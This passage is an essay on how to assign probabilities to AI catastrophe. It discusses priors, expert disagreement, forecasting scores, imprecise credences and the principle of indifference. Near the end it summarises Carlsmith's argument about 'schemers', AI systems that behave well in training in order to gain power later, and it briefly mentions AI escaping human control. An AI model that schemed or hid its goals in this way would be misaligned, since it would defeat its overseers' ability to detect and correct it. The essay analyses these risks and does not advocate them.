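This is 5,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the 5% of cases in which the calculation is wrong.

Confident predictions of doom are open to the same treatment. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. You think there is a 20% chance that it fails, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does. Then your credence should be

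0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.85, or about 85%.

The chance of survival has risen from 1% to 15%. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate for the same reason that it raises a very low one. The two examples in the table differ only in the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Credence after an argument for one in a million, with a 5% chance of failing | Credence after an argument for 99%, with a 20% chance of failing |
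|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in a million | 79.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 81.2% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 89.2% |

For the safety argument, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the figure in the left-hand column. Someone who puts that figure at 50% ends up with an estimate 25,000 times as high as someone who puts it at one in a million, even though they agree on the calculation and on how far to trust it. The estimate from the doom argument depends less on this figure, because the 80% chance that the argument is sound already contributes 79 percentage points. The figure matters more for people who doubt the doom argument more. If you think that argument has a 60% chance of failing, your credence in catastrophe is about 58% if failure leaves a 30% risk and about 40% if it leaves a 1% risk.

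So no one can use the formula to get from ignorance to a substantial estimate. The figure in the left-hand column is your credence once you set the argument aside, and you need some other reason for it. Someone who starts at one in a million, as Bob did in the lottery, can doubt every safety argument and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Alexander would then ask what supports that starting point, and that person could not answer by saying that nobody knows what will happen.

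The formula limits how much doubt can raise your estimate. If there is a 5% chance that the safety calculation is flawed, your credence in catastrophe cannot go above about 5%, even if a flaw would make catastrophe certain. To reach Alexander's 33%, you would have to trust the calculation much less or have positive reasons to expect a catastrophe.

### Why hard-to-analyse risks stay worrying

Ben Garfinkel noted on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He had in mind the ranking in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, where Ord wrote that the case for AI risk was the most speculative of any major risk he covered.

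Garfinkel suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If they could then study it properly, they would probably find it less dangerous. Climate researchers have models with some record of success, and evidence of how people and other species coped with past changes in temperature. When Garfinkel wrote, people studying AI had loose analogies, abstract arguments, programs that learned to play video games, and the single case of human evolution. They could not rule out the danger even if it was small, so they stayed as worried as they were at first.

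A sceptic might take this as a reason to worry less now. If you expect to be less worried once you understand a risk, why wait? But an expectation that you will *probably* become less worried is compatible with your present credence. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that a clear understanding of AI would lower your credence in catastrophe to 1%, and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 90%. Your credence today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

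0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%, or about 10%.

A patient whose doctor finds a lump is in the same position. If one in ten lumps of that kind is cancerous, a scan will most likely show that this one is harmless, but until it does, the chance of cancer is 10%. The patient would be wrong to act as though the scan had already ruled out cancer.

Garfinkel concludes both that the special concern about AI may mostly reflect how hard AI is to analyse and that the people who feel it may still be reasoning well. They may look misguided afterwards, just as nine in ten of those patients will if they lie awake before the scan.

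None of this makes 10% the right starting point. If people started at 10% for dozens of threats that they could later study properly, and nearly all of them turned out to be harmless, then 10% was too high for those threats and is probably too high for the next one. The 10% for a newly imagined threat is a first impression, unlike the doctor's one in ten, which comes from a record of many lumps.

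Garfinkel thinks that different starting points explain much of the disagreement about AI. Some people who are very worried ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, as though a high credence were the default and evidence had to lower it. Garfinkel starts from a low prior and feels that others have to persuade him to raise it. He adds that nobody knows how to choose a prior here, and that it isn't even clear what "prior" means in this case.

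Weak evidence does little to bring together people who start with very different estimates. Suppose the arguments for catastrophe are three times as likely to look this convincing if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who starts at 50% should rise to 75%, and someone who starts at 1% should rise to about 3%. They can therefore agree about every argument concerning AI and still give estimates 25 times apart. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely in a dangerous world, they would end up at 99.9% and 91%, and their starting points would matter much less.

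### A parallel from climate economics

Economists and psychologists have also argued that uncertainty about climate change is a reason for more concern. They usually start from climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate has long been about 3°C, with a wide range on either side.

Their argument depends on damage rising faster than temperature, so that each extra degree does more harm than the last. Suppose damage is the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C has the same average warming, but the average damage is (1 + 25) ÷ 2, or 13 units, because the hotter outcome adds 16 units and the cooler one removes only 8. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014), Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. When they kept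 the average warming at about 3°C but made the spread of possible values five times as wide, the average damage rose from about 9.3 units to 14.8.

People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited record with hardly any extreme events. When the economist Martin Weitzman allowed for uncertainty about that spread, extreme warming became much more probable than a standard bell curve would imply, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) gives his rough guess, based on 22 studies, of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain. In his model, the expected loss has no upper limit unless economists put a finite value on the survival of civilisation.

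Other economists have qualified these results. Nordhaus (2010) stressed that Weitzman's conclusion holds only if the tails are fat and people are strongly averse to risk. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, noted that temperatures take longer to reach their final level if the climate is very sensitive, so economists who discount distant harms may give the worst cases less weight. Lewandowsky and colleagues had earlier responded to a similar point, arguing that a more sensitive climate also reaches any given temperature sooner.

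Extinction either happens or does not, so it has no equivalent of the squaring in the climate example, where more warming does more damage. If the loss from extinction is the same size whenever it happens, the expected loss is that size multiplied by the probability. Someone who is sure that the chance is 10% and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19% both have a credence of 10% and should expect the same loss. The climate argument still applies to AI accidents that could be small or large, up to the point where everything has been lost.

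Disagreement among experts does not raise the probability of a yes-or-no event either. Lewandowsky and colleagues show that when experts disagree more about the chance of passing some temperature, but their average stays at 20%, the true chance is more likely to be well above 20% and also more likely to be well below it. Anyone who trusts the experts equally should still say 20%. The wide spread of expert estimates about AI is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a catastrophe.

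If an event happens when some quantity crosses a threshold, greater uncertainty about that quantity can make an unlikely event more likely and a nearly certain one less likely. In a simulation by Lewandowsky and colleagues, warming averaged 3°C. When they widened the spread around that average, the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, but the chance of more than 2°C fell from about 99% to 57.5%.

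An AI catastrophe might depend on whether AI systems become powerful enough to escape human control. If so, someone confident that they will stay well below that threshold should raise their estimate of catastrophe on learning how little anybody knows, and someone confident that they will cross it should lower theirs. How far each should move depends on where the threshold is and how wide the uncertainty is, and nobody has measured either for AI.

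## The view that no probability should be given at all

Alexander and Ord both assume that a careful person can estimate the probability of catastrophe, at least roughly. Other writers think nobody can justify an estimate, high or low. Some of them object only when governments rely on such estimates, and others reject the estimates altogether.

### Where a number could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

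An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. There is never a single correct reference class, but for car accidents a different choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that someone estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro could use failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions as the reference class.

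People have tried to estimate the risk from AI using reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. One of their readers suggested meetings between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class gives a high estimate, while past inventions give a low one, and we cannot use data to choose between them.

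Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They infer how often large ones strike from thousands of small impacts, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power a human-level system would need, which usually assumes that the system must match the brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

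Even plentiful data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. The death tolls in a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a regular curve. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended that curve to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. But the curve held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extended it over a further ten-millionfold range. A slight bend in the curve would have made the result at least a thousand times smaller.

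That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the forecasting tournament they cite, estimates still differed more than a hundredfold after months of debate. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at between one in 100 billion and one in ten. Most of those answers must be badly wrong, so a stranger's estimate should hardly change anyone's mind, but it doesn't follow that people should have no credence of their own.

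titotal also describes a mistake that readers of Alexander might make. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows little about volcanoes and does not want to sound overconfident, so he gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed could have done better by remembering that no such eruption has happened in recorded history. His ignorance gave him no more reason to say 5% than to say one in a million.

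Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice. They accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic exercise and think companies may find them useful. They object that a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom to those people, and that nobody can explain where these numbers come from. Someone could accept this and still privately put the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

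### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is not enough reason to believe a probability the forecaster cannot explain. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, they say, nobody should believe it. They also argue, with a supporting calculation about scores, that nobody could tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

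Two scores are common. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better.

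Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F reports it exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

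F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. On those events, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 under the log score and 0.000033 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, both advantages are a hundred times smaller.

Luck affects the scores much more than F's advantage does. The variance of a single score is roughly 0.1, so the average of *N* scores typically differs from its expected value by about √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage can be detected only when this difference is much smaller than the advantage. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the advantage is roughly proportional to ε² under the log score and ε³ under the Brier score, so detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ forecasts, respectively. If ε is 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

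This shortcut drops several constants. Restoring them raises the log-score figure about twentyfold and doubles the Brier figure. Having F and G answer the same questions changes the figures much more, because most of the luck then affects both equally and cancels out.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed, by the shortcut | 100 million | 1 trillion |
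| Forecasts needed, with the constants | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Forecasts needed if both answer the same questions | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

Of those 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. G expects ten of these events to happen and F expects five, and it takes roughly that many questions to tell which is right.

Larger exaggerations take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 separate events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". But their point about the aliens is stronger than their calculation. Nobody has 300 possible AI catastrophes to test forecasters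 on, and a good record on bankruptcies or lightning strikes might not carry over to AI.

They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of the range. The best report is actually the average. A forecaster who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report 5.05% under either score. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it is also the right credence, so scoring has not inflated the estimate.

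If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Researchers have instead tried rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers, which worked well for questions about Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to work badly for AI, because people with little evidence may stay close to figures already published.

### Why some forecasters want numbers anyway

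Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks people need numbers because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) also argues that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%.

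The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. Hickman does not mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman's main argument for giving probabilities is that they make forecasters accountable. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. One invasion cannot show that any of these figures was right, but readers can use a public record of many such forecasts to see whose judgement to trust. Hickman would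 give less weight to people who dismiss AI as hype after its progress has repeatedly surprised them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, but they differ from her over extinction. A good record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's forecast of when very powerful systems will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecast of whether people will be able to control those systems, because nobody has yet been able to check forecasts of that kind.

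Narayanan and Kapoor are not entirely neutral themselves. They conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so they cannot be confident about that either. They could answer that people can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A doctor may know that a drug prevents strokes without knowing a patient's chance of having one. But the doctor has evidence from trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument about restrictions to a later essay. They also list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that the burden of evidence falls on people who want restrictions.

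Another reader asked what the probability is supposed to measure. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as they make them useful. A single figure for AI catastrophe therefore combines a guess about the danger with a guess about how people will respond. Forecasters can separate the two by stating conditions, as Marcus Williams did when he assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even then, they have to guess how hard companies will try to keep their systems under control.

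### The followers of Popper

Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict future knowledge. Some of his followers infer that probabilities about the long-term future are meaningless. The most prominent is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing. In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, he imagined someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy. That person could not have included nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could supply energy. Someone who somehow knew about nuclear power might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. They would also have been wrong, because they could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it.

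Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which does not. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they have a good explanation of it, and because human affairs would have to change enormously before anyone could move the planet. He allows probabilities for asteroids from the asteroid belt but not for those from further away. When Walker asked about Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, Deutsch said people should not use such figures to set priorities. In a talk summarised in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, he said probability does not apply to such futures, because nobody knows what the possible outcomes are or what options people will have.

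Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climate forecasts also depend on technology and politics, so forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, replied that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters rely on trends, which eventually stop, as a child's growth does.

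Both have a point. Climate scientists can use physics to predict how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the Earth, but not how much people will emit, so they give separate projections for different levels of emissions. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked its panel about slow and rapid AI progress. But Masrani is right that no law connects rapid progress to catastrophe as physics connects carbon dioxide to warming, and this is the link that matters most for AI.

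Deutsch's conclusion still goes further than his argument supports. Nobody today can describe a future cure for pancreatic cancer, but people can think researchers are more likely to find one within fifty years than within five. Similarly, nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, but by a given date it either will or will not have caused one. Not knowing the ways makes a credence harder to justify, but the question is still meaningful.

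### What bets reveal

Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, defended Popper's side in *Is P Doom Meaningful*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. Chugg declined to give a probability of AI catastrophe because it would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day. Masrani would not say whether the chance of human extinction within a century was above one in a million. But he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse, which seems to show great confidence that it will not happen. He was willing to rate how strongly he believed something, perhaps on a ten-point scale, but he objected to calling the rating a probability because people then compare it with figures for volcanoes and asteroids that come from counting.

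Chugg argued that numbers add nothing to a discussion. If one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at one in 10 and another at one in 50, each will ask for the other's reasons, so he thinks they might as well start with the reasons. But if the experts disagree because they started from different priors, and neither gives a number, they may never notice the disagreement.

Shapira then offered them a bet on the election, in which they could risk $10 to win $1,000 and choose which candidate to back. Both found this attractive. Such a bet is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of winning is above 10/1,010, or about 1%, so someone who would happily back either candidate is treating each one's chance as more than 1%. Chugg agreed that he would eventually refuse if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. The amount at which he refused would show his credence more precisely, although his dislike of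 risk would also affect it. Chugg did not mind people calling this an expected value, provided they did not confuse it with what statisticians calculate from data.

Philosophers have a standard argument that credences, or numerical degrees of belief, must obey the rules of probability. Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, illustrates it with a person who is 90% confident that an event will happen and also 90% confident that it will not. That person would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.80 and pay exactly one dollar either way, so the person is certain to lose 80 cents. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Masrani replies that the argument assumes every belief comes with a single number, and that nobody has to accept that assumption.

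A reader of Masrani's *Re longtermism a response to the EA Forum part 2* replied that people can drop the numbers from their beliefs but not from their decisions. The reader asked at what odds Masrani would bet for and against an event, so that his bets could settle the matter. The reader later withdrew the comment, but the challenge is fair. Someone who offers no odds can't be caught in a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they still have to decide whether to buy insurance. Each such decision shows roughly how likely they think the danger is.

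Bets are weaker evidence of people's credences about AI catastrophe than about elections. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, and a person's choices about AI also depend on their money, their values and what they think other people will do. The betting reply shows that Chugg and Masrani act as if they had credences about elections, and probably about much else, but not that their credences about AI are precise or well grounded.

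Shapira also pointed to prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events. On Manifold, one such market, events that traders priced at about 70% happened about 68% of the time. Many of those questions had no large data set behind them, so judgement can produce reliable probabilities without one. Masrani answered that this accuracy might last only a year or so ahead, and that Tetlock himself called forecasts beyond ten years a fool's errand. This is a good reason to distrust a figure for 2100, but anyone who accepts the short-range accuracy can no longer claim that numbers based on judgement are always meaningless.

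### A range instead of a number

Shapira's election bet showed only that Chugg's credence in each candidate was above 1%. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs often are not, and should not be, more definite than that. An imprecise credence is a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. Defenders often compare it to a committee whose members each have an exact credence, where the person believes only what all the members agree on.

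An example from the philosopher Adam Elga, quoted in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), shows the appeal of this view. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, and several others think you may hold a range of probabilities here. Jennifer Carr takes a middle position, on which a single number is permissible even when the evidence is this vague.

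If your credence in AI catastrophe this century ranges from 1% to 50%, you can assert any claim that is true at every number in that range, and you should deny any claim that is false at every number.

| Claim | At 1% | At 50% | What you can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is more likely than a large asteroid impact this century | True | True | Yes |
| The chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand | False | False | No |
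| Catastrophe is more likely than not | False | False | No |
| Safety is more likely than not | True | False | Neither |
| The chance of catastrophe is above 10% | False | True | Neither |

You therefore cannot say that we are probably doomed, because no number in the range is above 50%, or that we are probably safe, because the range reaches 50%. If it ended at 49%, you could say that safety was more likely than not. But people who say we are probably safe usually mean something stronger. If they mean at least 90% safe, you cannot agree with them when the range extends above 10%.

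A range also doesn't let you treat the danger as negligible unless its upper limit is close to zero, and Alexander could ask what supports that limit just as he would ask what supports a single low number. Someone with no evidence at all might have to give a range of 0% to 100%, which would make every claim in the table unanswerable.

Roger White, another critic of imprecise credences, objected that they can make people unsure about things they know. Suppose you have a fair coin, and your credence in some obscure claim ranges from 1% to 50%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes "true" on one side of the coin and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on heads. The friend then hides which side is heads, and you toss the coin. It lands with "true" face up. So the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, and your credence in heads changes from 50%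 to a range of 1% to 50%. White found it absurd that reading one word could do this. Defenders reply that the result is right, because seeing the word links the result of the toss to a claim you know little about.

### Two bets and no answer

The objection that has drawn the most replies is about choice. Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. He imagined someone offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. The first wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so nobody should turn down both.

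Suppose your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the first bet loses $7.50 on average and the second gains $12.50. At 80%, the first gains $10 and the second loses $5. Your range doesn't settle whether to take either bet, so refusing each one seems reasonable. You could then refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. With any exact credence you would take at least one, because the average gains from the two bets always add up to $5.

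The problem does not arise at these stakes for someone whose range is 1% to 50%, because the second bet is good at every probability in that range. It does arise when the first bet wins $90 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second loses $70 if H is true and wins $30 if it is false. Taking both bets then guarantees $20, but the first bet is bad at 1% and the second is bad at 50%.

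You could avoid the trap by deciding in advance to take the second bet if you refuse the first. Elga's supporters find this odd, because refusing the first bet gives you no evidence about H and so should not change what you think of the second. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that someone with an imprecise credence can make a reasonable series of decisions. A July 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, revived his argument and used it against people who think our ignorance of the possible outcomes leaves us with no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

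Another option is to act on the midpoint of the range, which for 1% to 50% is 25.5%. Elga first objected that this amounts to having an exact credence. In a later correction, Elga accepted the philosopher Sarah Moss's point that the rule is worse than having an exact credence, because someone who follows it can bet in ways that no rational person with exact credences would.

Using the midpoint of a range of probabilities can make the chance that at least one of two separate dangers will happen look no higher than the chance of either one alone. In a committee of three, for example, one member might give a 60% chance that AI systems will take over by themselves and no chance that people will use them to destroy everything. Another gives the reverse, and the third gives no chance to either. The estimates for each danger range from 0% to 60%, with a midpoint of 30%. The estimates for the chance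 that at least one will happen have the same range and midpoint.

Elga's argument shows that a range of probabilities needs an extra rule before it can guide every choice. It does not show which number someone who knows very little should hold, and an arbitrary number gives definite advice only because the person picked it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Someone whose credence runs from 1% to 50% can agree to all of them. But that range includes values above and below 10%, so neither it nor Narayanan and Kapoor's advice settles whether to adopt a safeguard that is worth having only if the risk is above 10%.

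## Whether unknown outcomes can be treated as equally likely

The principle of indifference is the usual way to choose a single credence without evidence. It assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Keynes named it in 1921 and thought it needed strict limits. Optimists and pessimists about AI both rely on it, often without mentioning it.

### Dividing up the outcomes

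The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that shows the principle's appeal. You know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. Most people would put the chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass, who lives there, at about one in 1,000. Saying one in ten would seem to require some evidence about him.

The example works because everyone agrees on what counts as one person. Nobody has a similar way to count the possible futures of AI. A partition divides the possible outcomes into separate cases that together cover everything, and the probability of catastrophe that the principle gives depends on the partition.

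| Partition | Cases that are catastrophes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Catastrophe, muddling through, flourishing | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Extinction, permanent loss of power, neither | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Catastrophe and 99 ways for things to go well | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 99 kinds of catastrophe and one good outcome | 99 of 100 | 99% |

Alexander's rule that a completely ignorant person should say 50% corresponds to the first row. His example on Astral Codex Ten was the question "are bloxors greeblic?" Both words are made up, so nothing distinguishes the statement from its denial, and 50% seems reasonable. But the rule fails for three rival statements. Someone who gave 50% each to extinction, to a permanent loss of power without extinction, and to neither would have probabilities totaling 150%.

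People also know what "AI will kill everyone" means and know something about AI, so they are less ignorant about it than about bloxors. Alexander did not use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot. Anyone who does use it has to explain why they divide the possible outcomes into two cases rather than some other number.

Alexander himself objected to counting scenarios when the count favoured safety. He imagined someone listing a hundred ways the alien starship's visit might end, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, and concluding that the risk is 1%. A more inventive person could list two hundred and lower the estimate to 0.5%. He replied that the scenarios are neither equally likely nor equally specific. In one, the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.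 This is much more specific than a scenario in which they want to study us, yet each counts as one. A pessimist could inflate the estimate by listing a hundred weapons the aliens might use.

### Chords and cubes

Keynes tried to prevent this by restricting the principle to cases that cannot be split into further cases of the same kind. This restriction works for the faces of a die and the people in a town, but not for lengths or angles, which can always be divided further. The best-known paradoxes involve quantities like these.

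The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published one in 1889. Draw a circle, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. What is the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- **One third.** Choose two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite.
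- **One half.** Choose a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The triangle's sides are halfway between the centre and the circumference, so the chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius.
- **One quarter.** Choose any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

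Each method treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value, and the phrase "at random" does not specify which quantity to use.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler example, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is one half. But such a cube has a volume of one eighth of a cubic foot or less, so if every volume up to one cubic foot is equally likely, the chance is one eighth. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no more reason to spread their credence evenly over lengths than over volumes.

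### A risk that could be almost anything

The same problem arises for someone who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe could be anything from one in a million to 100%. Their credence should be the weighted average of those risks, which is about 50% if they spread their uncertainty evenly over the range.

Someone who doesn't know the risk could instead spread their probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude from one in a million to 100%. A risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 is then as likely as one between 10% and 100%. The median is 0.1%, because three of the six orders of magnitude are below it. The average is 1 ÷ ln(1,000,000), or about 7%. Most of that comes from the one-in-six chance that the risk is between 10% and 100%. The average risk in that range is about 39%, so it contributes 6.5 percentage points.

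| How the uncertainty is spread | Average risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, from one in a million to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to 1 | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Same, from one in a thousand | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| Same, from one in a billion | 4.8% | 0.003% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude of the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe, from one in a million to 1 | 92.8% | 99.9% |

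Someone who cannot estimate the risk even to within a factor of a thousand might therefore have a 7% credence in catastrophe while thinking the risk is as likely as not to be below 0.1%. This seems to support the view that ignorance rules out a tiny estimate, but the 7% depends on giving a one-in-six chance to a risk above 10%, which a sceptic would not accept. It also depends on applying the method to the chance of catastrophe. If the person applies it to the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead, their credence in catastrophe rises to about 93% (last row), and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either choice.

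### Counting arguments for catastrophe

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. In his reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz used one against optimism. If we really know nothing, he wrote, we should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible advanced minds and their values. Most arrangements of matter contain nothing that people would value, so he saw no reason to expect things to go well.

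Nearly every possible arrangement of a car's atoms is useless too, but factories reliably produce cars because workers do not arrange atoms at random. Mowshowitz similarly said that the Earth suits people because human intelligence has been shaping it, and he expects AI to take over that role. His argument therefore depends on whether people will lose control and on what goals the AI systems that replace them would pursue. The number of possible arrangements of matter does not help answer either question.

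Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) includes a counting argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training because they plan to gain power later. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More of the goals that lead to high scores therefore belong to schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

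Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there are many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than people, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He said this number came from his gut. Scheming would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since people might catch or stop the AI. His estimate is also far below the nearly 100% that counting alone would give if possible schemers vastly outnumbered the alternatives and all were equally likely.

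### Why neural networks do not just memorise

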